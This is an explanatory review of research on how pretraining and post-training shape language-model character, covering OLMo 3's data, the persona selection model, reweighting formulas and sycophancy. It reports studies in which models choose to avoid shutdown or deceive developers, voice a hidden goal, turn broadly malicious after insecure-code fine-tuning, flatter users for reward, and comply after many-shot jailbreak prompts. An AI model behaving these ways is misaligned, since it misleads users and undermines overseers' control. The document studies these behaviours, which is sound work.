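# How pretraining data shapes the character of language models before and after chat training

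## Base models, chat models and what counts as a disposition

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how probable each possible continuation is. Developers build the models behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in two broad steps. They first train a network to predict an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, which gives them a base model. They then train the base model on example conversations and on judgments of better and worse replies, until it answers as an assistant. This second step is called post-training, and it produces a chat model.

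Chat models differ in character, including their political leanings, their tone and how readily they flatter users. Developers put a good deal of work into these traits during post-training, and most research on them has focused on that stage. More recent studies examine how much of a model's character is already present in the base model, and how the choice of pretraining text affects it.

### The training stages

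Training is easiest to follow when a model's makers publish everything, as the Allen Institute for AI does for OLMo 3. The model comes in two sizes, with 7 and 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) lists the data for each stage of training.

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text: about 5.9 trillion tokens, a token being a word or a piece of one. Three quarters of it is web pages. At every position in the text the network gives a probability to each token in its vocabulary, and training adjusts the parameters to lower the average of

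−log p(next token | all tokens before it).

The pretraining loss is low when the network gave a high probability to the token that came next. The loss doesn't measure helpfulness or honesty, so the network is trained to predict a spiteful forum post in the same way as a kind one.

Midtraining continues the same prediction task on 100 billion tokens of selected text, heavy in mathematics, code and question answering. A further 50 or 100 billion tokens, depending on the size of the model, then teach OLMo 3 to handle long documents. The resulting base model has trained on more than human web text. About 14 percent of the midtraining mixture consists of instruction data (requests paired with answers) and "thinking traces" (passages of step-by-step reasoning). Ettinger and colleagues label more than half of the mixture as synthetic, which mostly means that other language models wrote or rewrote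 it. So a base model of this generation has already trained on a fair amount of assistant prose before chat training begins.

Post-training of OLMo 3 Instruct, the ordinary chat version, has three stages:

- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses 2.15 million examples, each a prompt with the reply the developers want. The model still learns by predicting text, but the text is now an assistant's. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, used the same collection, with some multiple-choice questions added, for models of their own. Two passes through it came to about 4 billion tokens, or one for every 1,500 in OLMo 3's pretraining.
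- Preference training uses about 260,000 pairs of replies to the same prompt. The method, direct preference optimization (DPO), raises the probability of the better reply relative to the worse one. The name suggests a panel of people choosing between answers, but OLMo 3's pairs come largely from other models. In many of them the "better" reply is simply the output of a large model and the "worse" reply the output of a very small one.
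- Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks uses about 172,000 prompts. The model writes replies and a program scores them, by comparing a mathematical answer with the correct one, running code against tests, or checking that the reply obeys an instruction about its form. Some 50,000 of the prompts are general chat, though, and there another language model gives the score. Even this stage therefore puts some pressure on manner as well as on correctness.

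The SFT stage of OLMo 3 Instruct starts from a sibling model, OLMo 3 Think, rather than from the base model. Think had already been trained on more than two million examples with reasoning traces, so a change between "base" and "SFT" in this family covers two rounds of fine-tuning.

The base stages took roughly 47 of the 56 days that the Allen Institute spent on its first 32-billion-parameter Think model. This does not show that pretraining dominates the model's character, because late training can have far more effect than its share of tokens would suggest. When Tice and colleagues added text about well-behaved AI systems only in the last tenth of base training, they got most of the benefit of adding it throughout.

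### What each model does with a bare question

In an invented example, someone types "How long should I boil an egg?" into a chat model and a base model. The chat model replies that seven minutes gives a soft yolk and ten a firm one. The base model might continue with "Should I salt the water? Why do the shells crack? We asked three chefs to settle it." This is a good prediction because, on the web, a line like that often opens an article, and such articles often contain more questions.

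In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested base models for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users or flattering them at the expense of accuracy. The models invented questions of their own so often that the researchers had to filter the output for phrases such as "Question:".

The usual way to get a base model to answer is to frame the text so that an answer is the likely continuation. Ettinger and colleagues write "Question:" before the prompt and "Answer:" after it. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes another way, which is to lay the text out as a dialogue between a user and an assistant. One early version put fourteen sample conversations before the real request. With a frame like this, the base model works as a rudimentary assistant without any change to its parameters.

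Researchers can therefore measure a base model's character only as it appears under a particular prompt. A prompt written like a quiz elicits the kind of text that follows quiz questions, while one that mentions an AI assistant draws on whatever the pretraining corpus contains about AI assistants.

### Three claims about a trait

In this report, a disposition is a stable tendency in what a model says or chooses when the prompt does not settle the matter. This excludes behavior the prompt asks for. If a prompt tells a model to play a grumpy sea captain, a grumpy reply does not show that the model has a grumpy disposition. Small changes in format can also change a model's answers, so researchers have to check that a tendency is stable. Tice and colleagues asked every question in eight formats, combining four variations in layout and wording with both orders of the answer options.

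Even so, "the base model has this trait" can mean three different things. We write r(M, c) for the share of model M's replies in context c that show the trait.

The weakest claim is that the base model can express the trait when prompted, meaning that r(base, c) is high for some context c. Marks and colleagues give a sample from the unpublished base version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the prompt, a former colleague asks a man for a reference for a job that the man also wants, and the model has him write a lukewarm one. The model can therefore write a self-serving character, but any model that predicts novels and forum quarrels well can write both self-serving and generous characters. A positive result of this kind is almost no evidence of which traits a user will encounter.

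The claim that the base model expresses the trait by default is more interesting. It concerns how high r(base, c₀) is, where the context c₀ is a plain assistant frame that gives no hint about the trait. Tice and colleagues told a base model of 6.9 billion parameters that it was an AI assistant and offered it two courses of action, one of them misaligned, such as avoiding shutdown or deceiving its developers. It picked the misaligned one 45 percent of the time. Choosing at random would give 50 percent, so the figure alone is weak evidence of any leaning. It becomes informative when compared with the result for a second base model, which had the same training plus about 1 percent of synthetic text about AI systems behaving well. That model picked the misaligned action 9 percent of the time.

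The strongest claim is that the trait survives post-training. Finding it in both the base model and the chat model is weak evidence for this, because post-training may have introduced it again. For example, SFT data also contain flattery, which could make a chat model sycophantic even if the base model's sycophancy didn't survive. A controlled test applies the same post-training, P, to two base models that differ in the trait and checks whether r(P(base 1), c₀) and r(P(base 2), c₀) still differ.

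Tice and colleagues ran this test by giving both models identical SFT and DPO, then prompting them to act as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. The models chose the misaligned action 34 and 9 percent of the time, so the gap survived. Results from a third model show why a base model's default behavior and what survives post-training need separate measurements. Its pretraining included extra text about AI systems behaving badly, and as a base model it chose the misaligned action slightly more often than the ordinary one, at 51 percent against 45. After post-training it chose that action less often than the ordinary one, which the base-model ranking would not have predicted.

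### Which models allow the test

A finished chat model shows the combined effects of all its training. To separate these effects, a researcher needs the base model and preferably a saved copy, or checkpoint, from each later stage. Tracing a trait to particular texts also requires the training data. Developers of "open-weight" models often don't release all of this, since the term means only that the final parameters are available. Developers of fully open models also publish data, code and intermediate checkpoints. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on OLMo 3's predecessor, came with thousands of intermediate checkpoints.

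Four open families supply much of the evidence. The figures for post-training data are from Yang and colleagues, who did not cover Apertus.

| Family | Developer | Parameters | Pretraining corpus | SFT examples | Preference pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | Allen Institute for AI | 7 and 32 billion | public | 2.15 million, 2 passes | 260,000 |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 3 billion | largely public | 1.44 million, 5 passes | 169,000 |
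| Tülu 3 | Allen Institute for AI, on Meta's Llama 3.1 | 8 billion (version tested) | not public | 939,000, 2 passes | 273,000 |
| Apertus | ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre | 8 and 70 billion | public | – | – |

Tülu 3 has fully open post-training, but it is built on a base model whose pretraining corpus Meta has not released. Researchers can therefore use it to find when a trait appears, but not which pretraining texts the trait came from.

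Comparing checkpoints can show how much a stage of training contributed to a behavior, which testing the final model alone cannot. In one of Yang and colleagues' results, the final OLMo 3 chat model sided with the user's stated opinion 93.5 percent of the time. Preference training added 2.2 points to that rate, and the reinforcement learning after it added 11.7. Without the checkpoints, many researchers would have attributed the behavior to preference training.

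OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the base versions of their current chat models, so outsiders can question the chat models but cannot compare them with their base versions. Some open-weight releases, such as Qwen 3 32B, also come without a base version. Outsiders learn about closed base models from samples that developers choose to publish, or by analogy with open models.

The analogy is loose. Open models are mostly small, and Yang and colleagues warn that their findings may not hold for larger ones. Much of the SFT data for open models also comes from commercial chat models that have been through preference training themselves. The Allen Institute, for instance, used GPT-4.1 to replace older replies in its collection. A habit that OLMo 3 picks up during SFT may therefore have begun in another model's preference training.

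### Neutral substrate or a set of characters

One view of pretraining is that it produces a capable but neutral text predictor, with no particular values, which post-training then shapes. Tice and colleagues attribute this assumption to much of alignment research and reject it. The view still has some merit, because developers use post-training to specify what a good reply looks like, and it can change a trait substantially. On a test of social sycophancy, which counts behaviors such as needless validation and evasive advice, Yang and colleagues scored OLMo 3 at 53 percent as a base model and 84 percent after supervised fine-tuning. Some traits clearly come from post-training. For example, the fine-tuning data for OLMo 3 Think include 290 prompts about the model's own identity, and before training the larger version, the developers removed replies that gave it another model's identity.

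The other view is that pretraining yields a set of characters, and post-training selects one and refines it. Marks and colleagues call this the persona selection model. They include refinement because they do not hold that the finished assistant already existed in the base model.

Both camps can accept that a base model will express almost any trait if prompted, but they disagree about whether its defaults still matter after training on a couple of million example conversations. If pretraining leaves a neutral substrate, different base models should end up with much the same character after the same post-training. They should still differ if post-training selects from existing characters, especially on matters that the post-training data do not cover.

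The gap between 34 and 9 percent supports selection, but the experiment's setup made that result more likely. The safety examples in that post-training dealt mainly with misuse, such as toxic or dangerous requests, while the test questions were about deception and power-seeking. The experiment does not show whether the gap would persist after training aimed directly at those behaviors.

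## How predicting text produces characters, and which come first

Pretraining trains a network only to predict the next token, not to play characters. It still learns to write in many voices because people wrote most of the text, and someone who writes one paragraph in a certain way will probably write the next the same way.

### Why a predictor has to guess the writer

Andreas (2022) demonstrated this in *Language Models as Agent Models* with a toy encyclopedia. Three types of author write it in equal numbers. A-type authors believe one set of statements, B-type authors believe another, and O-type authors believe both sets, even where they contradict each other. Each article lists things its single author believes, with no label for the author's type.

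Suppose the two sets are the same size and don't overlap, and an article opens with four statements from set A. A network that ignored the opening would give another A statement a probability of 50 percent, the average across the encyclopedia. It can predict much better by inferring the author's type. A B-type author would never produce this opening, and an O-type author would produce it only one time in sixteen, so the odds are 16 to 1 that the author is A-type, and another A statement is about 97 percent likely. If one follows, the loss from predicting the set is 0.03 instead of 0.69 (in natural logarithms). Because training lowers the loss, the network learns to keep track of authors even though nobody has labeled them.

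Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 such articles. A simple classifier could identify the author's type from the network's internal state at the fifth token of an article with 98 percent accuracy. The network also used this information when writing. When Andreas set its starting state to the average for A-type articles, it wrote as an A-type author 89 percent of the time. Without this change, it produced all three types in roughly equal numbers, so it makes little sense to ask which set of statements the network as a whole believes.

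Something similar happens with real text. Andreas recounts a 2017 experiment in which Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews without showing it the star ratings. A single unit came to track whether a review was favorable, and predicted high or low ratings with 92 percent accuracy. Raising or lowering the unit's value changed the tone of the reviews the network wrote.

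The inference can fail. In one of Andreas's samples, a version of GPT-3 writes about a narrator who had never eaten grilled cheese before their mother died, then has the narrator recall that she always made it for them.

A persona is broader than an opinion about a product. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for the traits, values and style that persist across everything one speaker writes. The same person may write formally at work and casually to friends, but how they respond to each situation stays constant, which makes a persona useful for predicting text.

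### The mixture formula

Write *x* for the prompt, *y* for a possible continuation and *z* for a persona. An ideal predictor of a corpus with many writers would compute

P(y | x) = Σ_z P(z | x) · P(y | x, z).

Each persona contributes the continuation it would write, weighted by how probable that persona is given the prompt. Bayes' rule supplies the weights:

P(z | x) ∝ P(z) · P(x | z).

Here P(z) is the persona's share of the corpus, and P(x | z) is the fit, or how probable the prompt would be if that persona had written it. The sign ∝ means the products must still be divided by their total so that the weights add up to one.

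The table uses an invented corpus with three personas and a prompt laid out like a help-desk conversation. The last two columns show what happens when the professional adviser's share falls to 1 percent and the forum poster's share rises by the same amount.

| Persona | Share | Fit | Share × fit | Weight | New share | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum poster | 60% | 0.001 | 0.0006 | 9.7% | 69% | 38.5% |
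| Academic | 30% | 0.002 | 0.0006 | 9.7% | 30% | 33.5% |
| Professional adviser | 10% | 0.05 | 0.0050 | 80.6% | 1% | 27.9% |

In the first corpus, the adviser has a tenth of the text but 81 percent of the weight, because a help-desk prompt is fifty times as likely to come from an adviser as from a forum poster. In the second, that ratio is the same, but the adviser drops to 28 percent and the forum poster becomes the likeliest character. Predicting the likeliest character in both corpora therefore requires both the token counts and the prompt, since token counts alone would predict a forum poster each time and the prompt alone would predict an adviser.

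The weights also change during the reply, since each word the network writes becomes part of the text it continues. Suppose that in the first corpus the reply opens with a sneer, which the forum poster is twenty times as likely to write as either of the others. The poster's weight jumps from 10 to 68 percent, and more sneering becomes likely. As Andreas points out, the network has no commitment to any set of beliefs until the words it samples create one. This is why a base model can answer courteously on one run and rudely on the next, and stay in character both times.

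*R²A* (2026) uses the same decomposition, but with an integral in place of the sum because personas have no sharp boundaries between them. It calls the first factor persona selection and the second persona realization, and adds that a network needn't contain a separate module for each. A real network only approximates the ideal predictor that the formula describes, and may blend personas that never appear together in the corpus.

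### Testing share against fit

*Story Imprinting* (2026) comes close to a direct test. The researchers generated 8,000 short stories, half about a polite, helpful character and half about a dismissive one. In half of each set, another character says not to do something, and the helpful character starts talking about bees, or the dismissive one about crows. A second version swapped the animals, in case one was easier to learn. The researchers fine-tuned a chat model, Kimi-K2.6, on the stories and then held ordinary conversations with it. When the user said not to do something, the assistant talked about the helpful character's animal about 50 percent of the time and the dismissive character's about 10 percent.

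The shares were equal, so fit is the natural explanation for the preference. The preference reversed when the researchers instructed the assistant to be dismissive. This means the network had learned both habits, and the character it was playing determined which one appeared. The gap also narrowed when the rival character was more like an assistant. It was 30 percent to 20 percent when the rival was a polite person who asked for help instead of giving it.

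Some factors that affect fit are hard to predict. In another experiment, the stories differed only in the university named on things like mugs and sweatshirts. Nobody had trained the assistant to have a university, but GPT-4.1 picked up the habits of characters from places like Yale and MIT 49.6 percent of the time, compared with 21.7 percent for characters from less selective universities. In preliminary experiments, stories about AI characters did not produce significantly more transfer than stories about humans, although an AI would seem the closer match.

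All these results come from fine-tuning on a few thousand stories with little other text mixed in. The researchers found a similar preference in a base model, but the transfer was much weaker when they mixed the stories into text resembling a pretraining corpus.

Token counts also don't show when in training a model sees the text. Minder and colleagues planted a persona in pretraining by inserting short first-person moral reflections into about 10 percent of documents, which made up roughly half a percent of the tokens. One model of 3 billion parameters trained on the reflections from the start and another only at the end, with the prediction loss covering exactly the same tokens in both. After identical post-training, the early model scored 19 points higher at avoiding the risky option in moral dilemmas. This seems to conflict with the result from Tice and colleagues, who got most of their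 benefit from text added in the last tenth of training. The choice of test may explain part of the difference, because Minder and colleagues also found that late training was enough for resisting attempts to extract harmful answers.

Their planted persona helped less when the post-training replies came from ordinary datasets and were not in its voice. They call the missing step "persona binding". In the formula's terms, the persona had a share of the corpus, but the assistant's prompt did not fit it well enough for the model to adopt that persona.

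### From simulators to the persona selection model

The pseudonymous writer janus proposed the general picture in the essay "Simulators" in September 2022, a few months before Andreas's paper. "Simulators" compares a text predictor to a law of physics and the characters to things that happen under that law. A network can write a poisoner's plans and then the detective's, and neither character's goal is a goal of the network. Andreas made a narrower claim, that networks sometimes form approximate and partial representations of a writer's beliefs, desires and intentions, and that these affect what the network writes next.

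In 2023 Shanahan and colleagues described chat models in terms of role play, to argue for caution about treating them like people. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) group this account with janus's essay as the "simulators framework". They note that, on one reading, the framework leaves no individual to talk about, only a network that is deeply unlike a person and characters that exist only while they are being played. They see later work as treating the assistant character as more important, because developers work so hard to make that one character stable and reliable.

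This later work includes the persona selection model, published by Marks and colleagues in February 2026. They credit the idea to janus, Andreas and Shanahan, among others. On their account, pretraining leaves the network with a range of hypotheses about who "the Assistant" in a dialogue might be, some helpful, some rude, some manipulative. Each post-training example is then evidence that gives more weight to characters who would have given that reply. The resulting character's traits largely determine what users see. On this view, the way to predict a chat model's behavior is to ask what that character would do.

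Under this theory, post-training can still teach skills that no persona in the corpus had, such as the syntax for operating a developer's software tools. It also leaves a range of possible assistants, which a prompt can narrow further. Marks and colleagues use this narrowing to explain one kind of attack, in which a long prompt full of examples of the assistant complying with harmful requests gives the model overwhelming evidence that this assistant complies with everything.

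### How good the evidence is

The most persuasive evidence comes from models that were trained on a narrow task and changed in broad ways. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to insert security flaws into code, and it began to express a wish to harm people in conversations unrelated to programming. Another model, trained to use archaic names for birds, answered other questions as if it were the nineteenth century, including that the United States had 38 states. Marks and colleagues explain both results by asking what sort of person would write the training examples. A variant of the first experiment, in which the user asks for insecure code, supports this explanation. The code is the same, but writing it no longer suggests malice, and the broad misbehavior does not appear.

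One objection is that the theory would have explained the opposite result just as easily. Most people who write insecure code are careless, not malicious, so if the model had stayed friendly, that could also have been explained as a sensible inference about the code's author. The formula partly resolves this objection. Although careless authors are much more common, the training examples contain flaws in simple tasks for no apparent reason, which fits a malicious author better than a well-meaning one. The malicious persona's weight should therefore rise, even if it stays small. This prediction is weak because it gives the direction of the change but not its size.

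The behavioral examples are vivid but inconclusive. When researchers began a reply for Claude Opus 4 with a thought about not revealing its secret goal, the model wrote that the goal was making paperclips, a stock example from writing about AI catastrophe. Post-training seems unlikely to have rewarded that answer, so it probably came from the pretraining data. But the researchers had already written a secret goal into the reply, so the result shows only what the model can express, not what it does by default.

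Evidence from inside the networks also fits the theory. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that classifiers detect emotion as accurately from the internal states of base models as from those of instruction-tuned models. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found internal directions for character traits early in pretraining, and *The Assistant Axis* (2026) looks for the default assistant's place among other characters. Marks and colleagues caution that features a network reuses from pretraining may be easier to interpret than features it learns later, in which case present methods would overstate the amount of reuse.

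*Story Imprinting* raises a different difficulty. The training stories were about other people and gave no direct evidence about who the assistant is, and no familiar type of person responds to a prohibition by talking about bees. The researchers suggest that the network matches patterns in its internal states. On this account, a helpful character in a story and a helpful assistant in a chat put the network in similar states, so whatever followed the first tends to follow the second. Resemblance between characters would still matter, but the assistant could pick up single habits from characters it resembles without the network selecting a whole persona.

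### What might lie outside the persona

Marks and colleagues state two doubts about their own theory. One is whether post-training also gives the network goals that belong to no persona. They describe a spectrum of views on this. At one end is the "masked shoggoth", a popular internet image of a tentacled monster, borrowed from H. P. Lovecraft, holding up a friendly mask. On this view, the network has its own goals and plays the assistant only as long as that serves them. Improving the assistant's character would then not guarantee that the system behaves well in unfamiliar situations. At the other end is the "operating system" view, on which the network runs the assistant as a computer runs a program, and all the goals belong to the character.

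One of the positions in between is what Marks and colleagues call a router. Suppose a developer trains a chat model to keep users engaged, and the network learns to switch personalities whenever the user seems bored. None of the personalities has the goal of keeping the user talking, but the system as a whole works toward it.

Post-training consists almost entirely of dialogues in which the assistant does things a helpful person might do. Adapting characters the network already has is an easy way to fit such data, which is a reason to expect those characters to account for most of the assistant's behavior. A reason to doubt this is that reinforcement learning can create goal-directed behavior from scratch. Programs have learned to play Go and chess at a superhuman level without any human examples, and so without any persona to adapt.

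One experiment shows that a post-trained network no longer only predicts text. Marks and colleagues wrote a message in which the user promises to flip a coin, then ask for help with a harmless dice problem if it lands heads and for a program to poison a city's water if it lands tails. The text stops just before the result, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued it with "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent. Its base model stayed close to even across many versions of the test. Because the user flips the coin and writes the message, merely predicting the assistant's lines can't explain the preference for heads. Defenders of the shoggoth view can say that the network has acquired preferences, and defenders of the operating system view can say that the assistant's traits now affect everything the network writes. Marks and colleagues don't think such observations show which view is right.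 They also note that post-trained models mostly write like base models outside the chat format, which is hard to reconcile with a hidden agent that is always pursuing something.

Other philosophers doubt that there is a lasting character. Beckmann and Butlin discuss Jonathan Birch's argument that little more than the transcript connects one step of a conversation to the next, so the partner we seem to be talking to is an illusion. They reply that internal states carried forward from earlier words also link the steps. In Llama 3 70B, predicting the token after the first hundred draws on about 64,000 such links. The network therefore doesn't have to work out who is speaking again at every word. Birch could still deny that these states amount to a persisting mind, since the network computed them from the transcript, but a character needs much less than that to stay consistent.

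Marks and colleagues are also unsure whether their theory will hold in the future. Networks learn personas in pretraining, so longer and more intensive post-training might make them less persona-like. It might also gradually change the assistant until it no longer resembles anyone in the corpus, without ever replacing it. Developers expanded post-training substantially during 2025, but Marks and colleagues' impression, which they did not measure, is that the theory was no less useful by the end of the year.

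## How post-training reweights what the base model already does

In the persona selection model, post-training gives more weight to some of the characters a network can already write and less to others. For preference training and reinforcement learning, a standard formula gives the size of this shift. The formula describes an ideal training run, but it shows why two base models can differ after the same training.

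### The reweighting formula

In this kind of training, developers reward a model for good replies and penalize it for drifting from the model it started as. Write π₀(y | x) for the probability that the starting model gives reply *y* to prompt *x*, π(y | x) for the probability after training, and r(x, y) for the reward, a number that scores the reply. Training tries to maximize

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

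The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(π/π₀) over the replies the new model writes. It is zero when the two models match and grows as the new model favors replies that the starting model rarely gave. The positive number β sets the strength of the penalty.

At the best trade-off, moving a little probability from one reply to another gains nothing, so r − β log(π/π₀) must be the same for every reply. Rearranging gives

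π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. *EXACT* (2026) sets out the proof and credits the result to Rafailov and colleagues, who introduced DPO in 2023. DPO skips the explicit reward, but as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, its loss comes from the same solution.

The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) treats the starting model as the prior and uses exp(r/β) in place of the likelihood, whether the reward comes from human preferences or from a program that checks answers.

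Dividing the formula for one reply by the formula for another removes Z:

π(y₁)/π(y₂) = π₀(y₁)/π₀(y₂) · exp((r₁ − r₂)/β).

If two replies earn the same reward, training doesn't change the ratio of their probabilities. A reward that only checks whether code runs therefore leaves curt and friendly correct answers in their original proportions. Rare replies stay rare because the reward multiplies their small starting odds. If the starting model gives a reply one time in a million and the reward multiplies its odds by 20, the trained model gives it only about once in 50,000. Raising it to even odds would take a reward advantage of about 14β, and no finite reward can raise a probability of zero.

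Suppose every flattering reply gets a reward 3β higher than other replies, which multiplies the odds of flattery by about 20. A base model that flatters 10 percent of the time goes from odds of 1:9 to 20:9, or 69 percent. One that flatters 1 percent of the time goes from 1:99 to 20:99, or 17 percent. The same training widens the gap between the two models from 9 percentage points to 52, although the first model's odds of flattery remain 11 times the second's.

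This example is simplified. Preference training normally follows SFT, so the relevant rates are those after SFT. The example also assumes that both models are trained with the same reward. But the model that scores responses is usually a fine-tuned language model itself, and Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* that such models keep value differences from their own base models.

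### When training amplifies a behavior

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, used the formula to work out when preference training makes a behavior more common. Let *p* be the share of the starting model's replies to a prompt that show the behavior. Let m₁ be the average of exp(r/β) over those replies and m₀ the average over all the others. In the notation used here (their β is the inverse of this one), the result is

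change in p = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)/Z.

The behavior becomes more common exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀, meaning it is over-represented among the starting model's high-reward replies, with the highest rewards weighted most heavily. The factor p(1 − p) is close to zero when the starting model almost never or almost always shows the behavior, so training then barely changes how often it appears unless the reward gap is very large.

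A few replies with very high rewards can determine whether agreement grows or shrinks, because m₁ and m₀ are averages of exp(r/β), not of the reward itself. Suppose every reply that corrects the user gets a reward of β, while 95 percent of agreeing replies get zero and the other 5 percent get 5β. Agreeing replies have a quarter of the average reward, but agreement still grows because m₁, the average of exp(r/β) for agreeing replies, is 8.4, while m₀, the average for correcting replies, is 2.7. With the same rewards and a penalty ten times as strong, agreement would shrink. When the penalty is strong enough, the direction of change depends only on which kind of reply has the higher average reward.

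Shapira and colleagues trace such a gap to the people who compare replies. Only comparisons between an agreeing reply and a correcting one can create it. Even if people prefer agreement in most of those comparisons, the gap may not appear, because a few very strong preferences for correction can outweigh many mild preferences for agreement.

To see how often reward models favor agreement over correction, researchers took factual questions in which the user leans toward a wrong answer and had a model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. Public reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts. Because the researchers asked for both kinds of reply, this figure describes the reward models, not how often a chat model would normally agree with the user.

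In a second test, the researchers sampled several of a model's own replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. This favors high-reward replies much as training does. As they sampled more replies per prompt, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward models had favored agreement and fell on the others. The result supports the predicted direction of the effect but doesn't show how much of a finished model's sycophancy arises this way.

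### Where the formula fails

Ordinary SFT raises the probability of the example replies and has no penalty for drifting from the base model. With unlimited data and training, both models in the flattery example would therefore end up flattering as often as the examples do. In practice, training stops well before that, and the examples cover only some situations.

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on a 3-billion-parameter chat model, using mathematics, science questions and tool use. The reinforcement learning had no KL penalty to keep the model close to its starting point, yet the model's scores on unrelated benchmarks barely moved as it learned each new task. SFT reached similar accuracy on the new tasks but weakened older skills. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found more forgetting after SFT.

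Reinforcement learning probably reweights existing behavior because it trains on replies the model itself writes, so it cannot strengthen a reply that never comes up. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this on a small image classifier that had to tell even digits from odd ones, where any even digit counted as a correct label for a picture of a four. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on arbitrary correct labels caused more forgetting than reinforcement learning did, but SFT on the correct labels closest to what the network already tended to output caused even less. The amount of forgetting depended on how far training moved the network, regardless of the algorithm.

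These experiments measured skills, so applying their results to character is an inference. If that inference holds, SFT is the stage best able to override a base model's habits, which would fit the jump in OLMo 3's social sycophancy during SFT.

Reinforcement learning can also move a model far from where it started if it continues long enough. Developers sometimes reset the reference, so that the penalty measures drift from a recent checkpoint instead of the original model. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that *k* such rounds, each run to its optimum, are equivalent to one round with β divided by *k*. In the flattery example, two rounds would multiply the original odds by 400 and bring the two models to 98 and 80 percent. After a third, they would be at 99.9 and 98.8 percent, and few users would notice a difference.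 The paper also found that resets gave better results in practice than lowering β, so the equivalence is only partial. Real training algorithms also only approximate the optimum.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The argument that post-training changes little goes back to LIMA, a 2023 paper in which Zhou and colleagues turned a base model into a strong instruction follower with only 1,000 examples. They proposed that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which format to use when talking to users. This became known as the superficial alignment hypothesis.

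Critics replied that results on many tasks keep improving with far more fine-tuning data. Part of the disagreement arose because the hypothesis didn't define "knowledge" or "capabilities". In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) replaced these terms with the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task when it can call the base model. The program may contain a prompt, compressed training examples or changes to the model's parameters, and all of these count toward its length.

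Without any adaptation, the base models solved between 2.6 and 29.6 percent of a set of school mathematics problems. Adapting the larger OLMo 3 with a program of only 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised its score to 72.2 percent. Reaching a base model's best score took a much longer program, about 5 million bits for the smaller OLMo 3. After post-training, lengthening the program beyond about 10,000 bits made little difference. By this measure, the skill is already available after pretraining, and post-training shortens the program needed to bring it out. However, the post-training data included training examples for this test, which may explain part of that reduction.

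Studies disagree about what post-training changes inside models and in their replies. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) found that much of the simplest part of the change is restyling, such as numbered steps or an opening "To find" that sets up an orderly answer. But *Represented but misread* (2026) found that post-training changed the network's early layers and how it takes in a question, and that this affected the quality of its judgments.

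Even if the hypothesis is right about skills, it only weakly supports the idea that character comes from pretraining. Tone and readiness to flatter are closer to what LIMA called format, which it attributed to post-training. And if a few hundred bytes are enough to bring out a skill, a similarly small amount may be enough to bring out a different character.

### Do models revert to the base model?

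In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) make the stronger claim that a fine-tuned model tends to return to its pretrained behavior when further training disturbs it, a tendency they call elasticity. In their theory, new data worsen a model's fit to each earlier dataset in inverse proportion to that dataset's size, much as a force stretches a weak spring more than a stiff one. The model therefore loses more of its fit to the alignment data, which are far fewer than the pretraining data. However, the theorem treats the model as if it had trained on all the data together, while real training happens in stages.

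In their first experiment, the researchers saved three checkpoints during one pass of SFT, then trained earlier checkpoints on the replies of later ones and later checkpoints on the replies of earlier ones. Training later checkpoints on earlier replies gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, across three models and three datasets. The smallest gap was 0.1719 against 0.1721, and the largest was 0.2268 against 0.3229. The lower loss may be partly because earlier checkpoints write more predictable text.

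The second experiment trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 positive examples, either favorable film reviews or safe replies, and then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. Models with more positive training initially scored higher on the positive behavior, but their scores fell faster during negative training before leveling off. The effect was larger in bigger models (from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters) and in checkpoints with more pretraining (from 2 to 3 trillion tokens). But the second round of training directly taught the negative behavior, so it is hard to tell whether the models were reverting to the base model or learning from the new examples.

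Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, addressed this by also using ordinary instruction data unrelated to safety in the second round. Safety still declined, and it declined faster when the original safety training had been narrow, such as when every refusal followed one template. The rebound also occurred in models trained to misbehave, which recovered after a few steps on harmless data.

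The models did not fully return to their original state, though. Huang and colleagues took models whose scores had fallen back to their original level and repeated the first round of training. The models relearned faster when the first round had been longer. Two models can therefore behave alike even though one still retains effects of earlier training.

Tice and colleagues provide the most direct evidence against elasticity. After SFT and DPO, they trained their models on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python programming. If the models were elastic, their rates of misaligned choices should have drifted back toward those of their base versions, but they stayed near their post-training levels. This test was much larger than earlier ones, with more than two million SFT examples before the added training, compared with at most 10,000 in Ji and colleagues' rebound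 experiment. But the added data resembled the post-training data, so it may have reinforced the chat model's behavior as much as disturbed it.

In a harsher test, Tice and colleagues fine-tuned the same models on harmful advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports. All of them became broadly misaligned, including the one pretrained with added text about well-behaved AI systems.

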